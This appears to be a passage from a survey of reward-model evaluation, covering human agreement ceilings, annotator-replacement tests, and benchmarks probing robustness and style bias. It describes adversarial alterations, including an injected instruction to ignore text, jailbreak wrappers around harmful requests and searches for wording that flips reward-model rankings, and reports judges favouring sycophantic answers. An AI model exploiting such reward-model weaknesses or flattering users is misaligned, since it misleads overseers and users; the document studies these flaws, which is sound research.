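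| 4–1 | 36% | 39% | 27% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 45% | 53% |

The assumption that designers make independent errors fits the splits much better. Under that assumption, even a 3–2 majority is right about 70% of the time, and a perfect model would match the five-designer majority on 83% of all pairs. The actual splits are slightly closer to the toss-up pattern than independent errors would produce, so the true ceiling is probably a little lower, but a score of 80% would not prove a leak. Judgments of chatbot answers may not follow the same pattern as judgments of graphic designs.

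### Agreement rates in preference data

Agreement varies widely between datasets. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) measured it for MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured it for MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The figures below for *TASTE* follow from its vote splits.

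| Data | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, chatbot answers | 72.6% | – |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench, chatbot conversations (three options) | 66% | 0.49 |
| MultiPref, chatbot answers | – | 0.28 |
| *TASTE*, graphic designs | 57.6% | 0.15 |
| ScholarQA-CS2, research reports (ties allowed) | 55.0% | – |

MT-Bench has lower raw agreement than the research reports in the row above it but a higher kappa. Its judges chose among three options, so they would have agreed less often by chance. With two equally common answers, MultiPref's 0.28 would correspond to about 64% raw agreement. Omar and colleagues found even less agreement on some other kinds of output, with 0.12 for two sets of image preferences, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for synthetic speech.

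How ties are counted can change these figures a lot. Hwang and colleagues' figure of 55.0% for ScholarQA-CS2 counts two experts as disagreeing when one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement were of this kind, so the 82.9% figure probably gives full credit.

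Agreement is also lower when the compared systems are closer in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs when comparing the two best of six systems, and on 73.1% when comparing the strong and weak systems. The same experts used the same instructions in both cases. With three systems, agreement was 57.0% for the best three and 64.1% for three of clearly different quality.

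An agreement rate depends on which pairs are compared as well as on who judges them. The 71.4% for research reports comes from a dataset that kept only the two best reports for each question, on the grounds that easy pairs teach a model less. Pairing strong reports with weak ones would probably raise agreement among the same experts, and with it the best possible score. For the same reason, an agreement rate measured on one generation of chatbots may be a poor guide to the best possible score for the next.

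### Why 75% looks respectable

If people agree with each other about 73% of the time, a reward model with a clean accuracy of 75% predicts a person's choice slightly better than another person would. By that standard, it has reached human level. In the simple noise model, however, it still scores nine points below a perfect model when tested against single labels, and 18 points below when tested against the majority of three labels.

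*DualEval* compared two reward models with real users' choices, excluding ties, on 120 to 376 pairs per subject, and found that the results varied by subject.

| Subject | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Expert knowledge | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The proprietary model, which its developers trained on more than five million human preferences, scores close to InstructGPT's agreement rate in three of the four subjects. *DualEval* doesn't report how often two users would agree on these pairs, so the model could be near the best possible score or about ten points below it.

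The ceiling is probably higher for mathematics, where the score on single users' votes was 87.5%. If users agreed only 73% of the time, the ceiling would be at most 84%. A long-run score of 87.5% would require them to agree on at least 78% of the mathematics pairs. The sample has only 120 pairs, so the margin of error is about six points, but higher agreement is plausible because a mathematical answer can be plainly wrong.

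The public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did very well in the *Poolwise* test but trails the proprietary model here by 6 to 17 points. Noisy labels can't be the main reason for its low scores on coding and everyday questions, because the proprietary model did much better on the same pairs.

These figures also help estimate the missing human score in the Contrast Instructions experiment. The reward models averaged 75.6% on its clean pairs. If one person matched the clean labels 73% of the time, as with InstructGPT, the reward models would lead by about 3 points on those pairs. On the altered pairs, the person would lead by at least 20 points, a shift of at least 23 points in the person's favor. This is only an illustration, since the clean labels come from forums, translations, tweets and summaries, where agreement may be higher or lower.

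### Tests for replacing an annotator

Comparing a model's accuracy with annotators' agreement rate is a rough way to decide whether the model can replace a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues propose a more direct method, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most of their experiments, between 50 and 150 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person match the remaining people. Suppose Ben and Cara prefer the first of two answers and Ann prefers the second. When Ann is left out, a model that picks the first answer beats her on that pair. If the model and Ann pick the same answer, both get credit.

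The researcher then compares the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ann with the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Because a model is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues let it fall short by up to 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. The researcher tests whether the model beats Ann after that allowance, using a statistical test corrected for the number of people compared. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

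They also prove that the best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority vote. Such a judge would do at least as well as the left-out person on every item. On data where people disagree, it would match individuals more often than they match one another, in line with the earlier formulas.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed with some form of prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench in the main experiment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the majority label on 68% of MT-Bench items, slightly above the experts' 66% agreement with each other, yet it beat none of the experts. The first percentage uses majority labels and the second uses pairs of individuals, so they don't measure the same thing. MT-Bench also had only about two votes per item, so leaving out one expert usually left only one vote for the model to match. With so little data,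 failing the test is weak evidence that the model was worse than the experts.

The original test requires the same people to judge all the items, which is rare in large preference datasets. AltRA-Test removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human votes per item, replaces one with the model's vote and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the rise in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably below 10%. For MultiPref, this would allow alpha to fall from 0.28 to about 0.21.

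Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each case. On MultiPref, replacing one person with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, so the model was closer to the group's shared judgment than a typical member was.

One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

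Passing the test means little when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for data with an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their preference datasets have a lower alpha than that.

Both papers tested language models that read the items and give a verdict. The same calculations would work for a reward model if the answer it scores higher is counted as its vote. But the tests can't detect a mistake that the model shares with most of the annotators, because both then vote the same way.

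## Tests in which the right answer should not change

Some tests reword a preference pair or add something irrelevant to it. A sound reward model should still rank the two answers the same way, unlike in Contrast Instructions, which moves answers to new prompts so that the ranking has to change. Leading reward models lose about 12 points of accuracy when a language model paraphrases the pairs, and much more under some stranger alterations. Researchers have seldom tested people on the altered pairs. They usually assume that people would still prefer the same answer, which is safe for some alterations but doubtful for others.

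### The 28 alterations in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues, of Meta and MIT, built reWordBench by altering items from RewardBench in 28 ways.

Nine of the alterations use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers. Another adds empty phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of each text. A third leaves both answers unchanged but puts the preferred answer above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. In the ocean example, the new prompt is "Dolphin and shark", then the instruction to ignore the text above, then the original question.

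Ten alterations imitate noise that might appear in a reward model's input. They include paraphrases by a language model, typing errors, speech recognition errors, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, as can happen in scanned text. Another is back-translation, in which a program translates the English text into Spanish and back five times.

Of the other nine, four apply only to Python code, one only to mathematics and four only to safety. The safety alterations surround a harmful request with a "jailbreak", text that people use to stop chatbots from refusing. In one item the user asks for a roofer's passport number, and a refusal should remain the better answer whatever text surrounds the request.

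The mathematics alteration targets a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct solution has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect solution has it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could pick the correct solution by its layout, without checking the mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts. In an item about the angles of a triangle, the correct answer of 76 degrees moves under the heading, and the wrong answer of 90 degrees moves into the box.

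Few alterations are perfectly neutral, so the benchmark measures only whether the two scores keep their order. Wu and colleagues found that the scores often changed a lot even when accuracy hardly did. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, so these changes could make training unstable, and the accuracy figures may understate the problem.

Counting rankings solves the problem of imperfect alterations only if both answers are altered in the same way. One of the Python alterations adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but a human reviewer might fairly object to working code with "bad" written on every line.

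### Results for leading models

Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models from the top ten on RewardBench's public ranking in December 2024, along with three generative judges and GPT-4o. The table below shows the average of their published results for the seven reward models, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Alteration | Reward models, before | Reward models, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
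|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quotation marks** | 86% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| **Preferred answer quoted above the prompt** | 86% | 66% | 88% | 85% |
| **Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13)** | 86% | 60% | 88% | 79% |
| **Typing errors (neighbouring keys)** | 86% | 81% | 85% | 82% |
| **Paraphrase** | 86% | 74% | 85% | 79% |
| **Back-translation** | 86% | 72% | 85% | 70% |
| **Speech recognition errors** | 86% | 73% | 85% | 73% |
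| **Lookalike letters** | 86% | 56% | 85% | 76% |
| **Mathematics layouts swapped** | 88% | 78% | 79% | 59% |
| **"# bad" on correct code, "# good" on faulty code** | 88% | 27% | 99% | 69% |
| **"# bad" on both programs** | 88% | 87% | 99% | 96% |

Quotation marks made almost no difference, so unusual-looking text doesn't always make the models fail. Lookalike letters, however, left the reward models close to chance. A Cyrillic "е" looks like a Latin "e", but software stores it as a different character, so the model receives familiar words as strings of rare symbols. A developer could probably prevent most of these errors by converting the letters back before scoring.

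Adding "# bad" to both programs left accuracy at 87%, so the presence of comments alone doesn't lower it. When the two programs had opposite comments, accuracy fell to 27%, far below chance, so the models' choices mostly depended on the comments rather than the code.

In the best-known result, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a leading reward model at the time, fell from 95.3% to 72.7% on the mathematics items when the correct and wrong solutions swapped layouts. The swap removes a clue to the correct solution and adds a clue to the wrong one, so a model that relies partly on layout scores too high before the swap and too low after it. Its accuracy on solutions with the same layout probably lies between the two scores. GPT-4o lost about 20 points, so a preference for one layout isn't confined to models tuned to do well on RewardBench.

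The model with the best clean accuracy among the seven lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations, but the top four were within about a point of each other on the full set of unaltered pairs, so a small change could reorder them. Individual results are stronger evidence that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. GRM-Llama3-8B scored 91.9% on the unaltered pairs and 27.6% when the prompt was in the Rot-13 cipher. The Skywork model with nearly the same clean accuracy (91.2%) scored 66.2% on the Rot-13 prompts.

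Two of the seven models scored only 71% and 79% on the unaltered pairs, which is oddly low for models near the top of the RewardBench ranking. RewardBench averages its results differently, but that probably can't explain the whole discrepancy, so the two models may not have run correctly. Leaving them out would raise the average on unaltered pairs to 89%, but the average drop on paraphrases would still be 12 points.

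### Results for a standard model

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model as a baseline for a training method that they hoped would make scores more stable. They used HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers, and trained the model to predict the ratings directly instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the model's accuracy in RewardBench's four categories. "Chat Hard" contains conversations in which the answers differ subtly.

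| Category | Unaltered | Altered, all types | Drop from paraphrase alone | Drop from other alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| **Chat Hard** | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| **Safety** | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| **Reasoning** | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The altered score for Chat Hard is close to chance. But the averages cover everything from added quotation marks to ciphers, so they depend on which alterations the researchers happened to choose. A benchmark with more ciphers would show larger drops, and one with more punctuation changes would show smaller ones. For someone who wants to know what happens when users phrase things differently, the paraphrase column is the most relevant, and its drops are much smaller outside the Safety category. (The figure for Reasoning is puzzling, since that category consists of mathematics and code,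 and the paper's appendix excludes both from paraphrasing.)

This model learned from ratings and still lost accuracy in every category. Bradley-Terry training therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness.

### Searching for an alteration that works

reWordBench applies the same alterations to every model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a group at ETH Zürich, describes a more aggressive test, in which a program searches for an alteration that flips a particular model's ranking of a particular pair. The researchers tried it on two models from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family and on two older models.

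In the paraphrase search, the program calculates how sensitive the scores are to small changes in each word or word fragment. GPT-4o then rewrites each answer at its five most sensitive places, with instructions to keep the meaning. The reward model scores the new versions. If the ranking hasn't flipped, the program repeats the process on the rewritten text, for up to 15 rounds.

The other main search adds a ready-made phrase to each answer. For instance, it adds a warning to the preferred answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and an endorsement to the rejected answer that it is helpful and safe. The program tries up to five such pairs of phrases in order, stopping at the first one that flips the ranking.

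The main data are 2,312 pairs from Anthropic HH, a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The program attacked only the pairs the model had ranked correctly, and the last two columns give the share of those pairs whose ranking it flipped.

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Correct before the search | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, 8 billion parameters** | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
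| **Qwen3, 4 billion parameters** | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |

For the Llama model, the 41% represents 586 pairs, or about 25% of the full set, so it does not mean that accuracy fell by 41 points. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 25 points either, for two reasons.

A search that starts from correctly ranked pairs can only turn right rankings into wrong ones, while an ordinary alteration also turns some wrong rankings into right ones. If ten of 80 correct rankings flip and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same, but a test restricted to the 80 correct pairs would show a flip rate of 12.5%.

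The other reason is that the program gets many attempts and needs only one success. Suppose each of the five pairs of phrases flips 10% of the correct rankings, independently of the others. The chance that at least one flips a given correct ranking is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, whereas a single pair of phrases chosen in advance would flip only 10%. With 15 attempts, a success rate of 3.5% per attempt is enough to reach 41%. Real attempts aren't independent, since each paraphrase builds on the last and several pairs of phrases may flip the same easy rankings, but the effect can clearly be large.

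An average drop measures how much worse a reward model does on text that nobody selected to mislead it, while a flip rate from a search measures how easily someone could find wording that misleads it. The flip rate matters for reinforcement learning because the optimiser also searches for wording that scores well. However, the optimiser can't edit both answers in a pair with help from GPT-4o, so these flip rates don't predict how often training would go wrong.

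The researchers also ran the searches on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the flip rates for the two Skywork models rose to between 63% and 85%. These figures deserve less weight because many of the preference labels may be wrong. The researchers used the dataset's own best answers as the preferred ones and, as the rejected ones, language model answers that an automatic measure found too different from the reference answers. Such answers can still be true, or even fuller and more useful. Before any alteration, both models agreed with the labels on only 28.4% of the pairs, far below chance, and flipping a model's ranking on those few pairs reveals little about its judgment.

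*Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines an alteration as meaning-preserving only if people would still prefer the same answer, but it reports no human judgments of the altered pairs. Its examples give some reason for doubt. In one, a user mentions feeling better when drunk, and the preferred answer begins by gently observing that the user seems to drink to calm down. After the search, the altered answer begins with "Wow" and describes alcohol as the user's "go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is much the same, but some people would find the new tone flippant and might prefer the other answer.

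The added phrases raise a similar difficulty. One item is about when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The correct answer, 2 August 1776, comes with a warning that it may be misleading, and the rejected answer, 4 July 1776, comes with an assurance that it is helpful. A historian would ignore both phrases, but someone who doesn't know the date has little other evidence and could reasonably choose the answer without the warning.

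### Alignment resistance and robustness

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller drop for a public reward model with 435 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on Anthropic HH, and the researchers tested it on the same 160,800 pairs.

They define "alignment resistance" as the share of pairs for which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, and report 26%. This is 100% minus clean accuracy, but measured on the training data, so the corresponding accuracy of 74% is less impressive than the same score on new pairs. Before training on Anthropic HH, the model scored 57%. The training corrected many rankings but also turned 8% of all pairs from right to wrong.

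Some of this resistance may come from bad labels. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after the extra training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. This suggests that "resistance" is a misleading name for part of the 26%, though it doesn't prove that the human labels were wrong, because two models can share a bias.

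To measure "alignment robustness", Revel and colleagues used a small language model to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone. Accuracy was 71% on the rewritten pairs, three points lower than on the full dataset. With about 1,600 pairs, the margin of error is roughly two points, so the true drop could be between about one and five points.

They then examined which changes in the text were associated with a flip from right to wrong. Of the five features they considered, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a flip rose by 12% to 13% when the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected answer became more positive. A 10% chance of a flip, for example, would rise to about 11%. This effect is small, and a much weaker result than the flip rates from a deliberate search.

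### Whether people would keep their ranking

None of these three papers reports human accuracy on altered pairs, so their results don't show how much the gap between reward models and people grew. If reward models lose 12 points and people lose 8, for example, the gap grows by only 4 points.

Wu and colleagues inspected some altered texts by hand and found them reasonable, but they acknowledge that these checks were small and that their paraphrases are not guaranteed to keep the same meaning. For typing errors, they rely on older research on reading, including a 1976 doctoral thesis on how people recognise words with misplaced letters. This research helps show that people can read a misspelled answer correctly, but they may still judge it to be worse than the original.

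For three of the alterations, including back-translation, they also required the new text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. Revel and colleagues also used a similarity measure. These measures can catch text that has become nonsense but can easily miss a small change that matters. The paired prompts in Contrast Instructions have similarities of 0.75 to 0.9, yet most pairs have different right answers. The papers used different embedding models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but high similarity doesn't guarantee that the same answer remains the better one.

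Research on other language tasks suggests that people often notice alterations meant to be subtle. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine methods that change words to mislead a text classifier, much like the word swaps in Shen and colleagues' attack on reward models. Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer and identified the exact altered word in about half of cases.

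*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* distinguishes between validity (people see the same meaning in both versions) and naturalness (they believe a person wrote the text). The 60.3% figure concerns naturalness. A reader can notice a strange word and still understand the sentence, so the figure doesn't show that 60% of such items are invalid. But naturalness matters more for preferences than for most other tasks, because people partly judge a chatbot's answer by how well it reads. If an alteration makes the preferred answer clumsier than the rejected one, people may change their choice even though neither answer's meaning has changed.

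Some alterations in reWordBench would almost certainly lower human accuracy. Few people can read a prompt in a cipher without decoding it letter by letter. In the paper's appendix, the example for one cipher, Rot-2, wrongly describes a shift of 13 letters when the text is shifted by two. A person might also mark down an answer that repeats words the prompt said to ignore.

Invalid items, in which the alteration changes which answer is better or leaves neither better, make the reward model look worse than it is. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of intact pairs, and an alteration leaves neither answer better in a fifth of them. The judge can match the old label only by luck on those pairs, so its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. If the alteration instead makes the rejected answer better in a fifth of the pairs, measured accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, even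 though the judge's ability hasn't changed. Human judges' measured accuracy would fall in the same way, but if nobody measures it, the whole drop looks like the reward model's failure.

In reWordBench's paraphrase tests, the average accuracy of the seven reward models fell from 86% to 74%. By the same arithmetic, damaged pairs could explain the whole drop only if paraphrasing had turned about 34% of the pairs into toss-ups or reversed the right answer in about 17%. Even a small manual check should have revealed damage on that scale.

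GPT-4o judged the same altered pairs, so its results give a rough limit on the damage. It lost about 7 points on the paraphrases. If damaged pairs caused all of that loss, they would also account for about 7 of the 12 points the reward models lost, leaving 5 to be explained some other way. With lookalike letters, GPT-4o lost 9 points and the reward models lost 30. The damage to human readers should be close to zero in this test, since the words look almost the same, so nearly all of the reward models' drop reflects a wider gap between them and human judges.

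With back-translation, however, GPT-4o lost 15 points and the reward models lost 14, so damaged text could explain the entire drop. In the ocean example, five rounds of translation turned the instruction to name two species into the statement "It names two animal species that live in the ocean." The rejected answer became "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean." GPT-4o and the reward models also lost similar amounts, about 12 points each, on text with speech recognition errors. GPT-4o might instead be as fragile as the reward models on such text, and only human judgments of the altered pairs could show which explanation is right.

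## Tests that set style against substance

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature of an answer's style at a time, such as its length, and compared how people and reward models judged the results. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Two other benchmarks pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better. Most reward models do badly on both, although one recent model family has nearly reached the top score on one of them.

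### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues, of the University of Pennsylvania and New York University, studied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). In one example, an answer about the benefits of exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, and its jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

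A language model that is told to add jargon to an answer will usually change other things too. It may tidy a clumsy sentence or drop a detail, and a reward model might then score the new version higher because it is tidier. To reduce this problem, the team used a double rewrite, known as RATE. GPT-4o answers the question, rewrites its answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The test compares only the two rewritten versions. Because GPT-4o rewrote both, the side effects should be similar in each.

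The published examples show that the method doesn't isolate a feature perfectly. The longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes a day, useful advice that the short one lacks. In the vagueness example, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics and the specific answer is prose, so they also differ in structure. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the instructions in the appendix, because the one for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This must be a misprint, since both answers would otherwise have kept their lists.

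Each feature has 100 pairs. The length, structure and jargon questions come from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions are about research on language processing, and people wrote 78 of them.

Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants from Britain and the United States. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

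The tests covered four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of the public Skywork preference pairs. They also covered three generative judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Write y′ for the version with the feature and y for the version without it. Over N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[ r(x, y′) > r(x, y) ]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[ r(x, y′) > r(x, y) ] − 1[ most people prefer y′ to y ] |

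Skew is how often the model chooses the version with the feature. The ideal skew is the rate at which people choose that version, which needn't be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model contradicts the human majority. A model can match people's skew and still be miscalibrated. If people and a model each choose the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skew is identical and miscalibration is 100%.

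The human majority supplies the label here, so a miscalibration of 39.4% is the same as an accuracy of 60.6%.

### Where people and models disagree

The table shows the reward models' results. Its last column follows from the agreement rates in the paper's appendix, and the limit for length follows from the 39.4% average.

| Feature | People chose the version with it | Reward models chose it | Reward models contradicted people | All three people agreed |
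|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | about 89% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 42% |
| **Sycophancy** | about 50% | less often than people | 40.6% | 22% |
| **Length** | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | 16% |
| **Jargon** | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 32% |
| **Vagueness** | much less often than the models | about 61% | over 50% | 57% |

These percentages seem to leave out pairs on which people tied or split three ways. For example, the appendix counts 89 length pairs with a clear majority, and 33.7% is 30 of 89. With about 90 pairs per feature, the margin of error is up to 10 points either way.

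People and reward models both chose the structured answer about nine times in ten, and the models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of pairs (the paper also gives a figure of about 15%). But a rule that always picked the structured answer would have disagreed with people even less often, on about 10% of pairs, so the models' low disagreement rate is no evidence that they can tell when a list suits the question.

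The jargon result is the most convincing evidence of a gap between reward models and people. People preferred the plain version in about four of five pairs, while the reward models were split almost evenly. The models disagreed with people on slightly more pairs than the 49% or so expected if their choices had been unrelated to people's. Always choosing the plain version would have reduced the disagreement to 21%.

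On length, people preferred the shorter version in two thirds of pairs, while the models preferred the longer one in three fifths. This difference is large, but the rate at which the models contradicted people is less informative because all three people agreed on only 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between the two versions would agree on 25%, or somewhat fewer if they sometimes called a tie. People leaned towards shorter answers but hardly agreed on which pairs, so no reward model could have matched the majority closely.

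The judges on the vagueness test agreed with one another far more often, but they were the least independent. They had chosen research questions for this test because they thought preferring vague answers to such questions would be a clear flaw. Outsiders might have been more willing to accept a broad overview.

Generative judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models did not favour sycophantic answers more than people did. GPT-4 had done far better than small reward models on Contrast Instructions, so a generative judge can be much better than a reward model at matching answers to questions and still favour sycophantic answers more. The generative judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

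Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlates with the choices of a reward model and of people. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs matter more, since they show that on average the model favored the features and people slightly disfavored them.

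### How a mild tendency becomes a strong rule

To find out where the models' tastes came from, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. (The paper calls these human choices, but the Skywork data include sets such as OffsetBias, which consists largely of machine-made pairs.)

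Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference in the labels could become close to a fixed rule in a reward model. Suppose the model's score depends only on whether an answer is structured. To predict the labels as well as possible, it must give structured answers a bonus b such that σ(b) = 0.655, which makes b about 0.64 points. The predicted probability then matches the labels exactly. But a test of accuracy counts only which score is higher, and the structured answer always scores higher, so the model chooses it every time.

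Real reward models also respond to content, which can outweigh the bonus. The two answers in a training pair often differ a lot in quality, but those in an altered pair have almost the same content, so a small bonus decides most of the altered pairs. If the rest of the score difference followed a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a bonus of 0.64 would win about 90% of pairs, close to the 89.5% the team measured.

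People's preference for structure also looks stronger on the altered pairs, at about 89% compared with 65.5% in the training data. Removing other differences lets a mild preference decide more cases, for both people and models, so a stronger preference on these pairs isn't a mistake in itself.

Rewarding a feature becomes a mistake when annotators were rewarding something else that tends to accompany it. Jargon is a likely case. Answers with jargon won slightly more often than not in the training data, yet people rejected jargon in most of the altered pairs. Perhaps knowledgeable answers tend to contain more technical terms, and annotators chose them for the knowledge. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to base its scores partly on the terms themselves, which researchers call shortcut learning. When GPT-4o adds jargon without adding knowledge, people see no benefit, but the reward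 model still gives a higher score for the terms.

This explanation works less well for length and vagueness. For both, the correlation between the feature and the annotators' choices in the training data was about the same as in people's judgments of the altered pairs, where people leaned towards shorter and more specific answers. The labels therefore don't seem to have taught the models to prefer long or vague text. That preference may come from the language models on which the reward models were built, but the experiment didn't test this. Retraining on pairs that penalise vagueness and jargon weakened the preference for each, so labels can change these preferences, but this doesn't show that labels caused them.

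### Subtle errors in three styles

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses altered pairs in which neither answer is meant to be more correct. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one answer is wrong and varies the style of both.

One question asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answer describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The wrong answer is the same except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon that links two particles. One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 points and the wrong answer 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, so the extra words changed the score more than the error did.

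The benchmark covers general chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the team used 23 examples to show GPT-4o how to corrupt a sentence with one error, then had it corrupt its own correct answers in the same way. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. Using the same model for both answers matters because many older benchmarks pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and a reward model can then pick the winner by recognising the strong model's style. The safety pairs are a partial exception because, for dangerous requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answers.

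GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer long** | easy | normal | hard |
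| **Right answer long and formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

A model that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so its reliance on style would be visible only in the three separate scores.

Of the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, which means it rated a longer or better formatted wrong solution above the right one nearly three times in four. Its overall average was raised by its 95.7% score on safety, where refusing a dangerous request and complying with it are easy to tell apart. Its average for the other three subjects was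 under 62%.

RM-Bench includes no human accuracy scores. Annotators checked the chat answers, and the team dropped a question if the right answer contained an error or the corruption had failed. This supports the labels but doesn't show how often a person who saw only the two answers would choose correctly. Many people couldn't say whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement. In one coding item, the program should round halves away from zero, but the wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15. Even some programmers don't know this. People who can't see the error might also choose the answer that looks more thorough.

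The RM-Bench paper found some sign that its benchmark predicts practical results. Across reward models trained on four different datasets, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of chatbots trained using those reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant. RM-Bench also covers only length and formatting. For instance, the paper reports that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias the benchmark doesn't measure.

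### Polished answers that miss the instruction

LLMBar, built by Zeng and colleagues, has 100 natural and 319 adversarial instruction-following pairs. The adversarial pairs come from four sources. The reward model trained on human choices scored 38.0% on the adversarial pairs overall, but its accuracy varied by source.

The largest group, with 134 pairs, resembles Contrast Instructions. The team searched for a similar but different instruction and used an answer to it as the wrong one. To make the wrong answer look better, they took it from a person or a stronger language model, while a weak model wrote the right answer. The reward model scored 38.1% on this group. It scored 30.4% on a second group of 92 pairs, for which GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. On Contrast Instructions, where both answers were people's favourites for their own prompts, reward models had scored close to 50%. The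 difference is probably due in part to the extra polish and in part to the team's selection of pairs that had misled ChatGPT.

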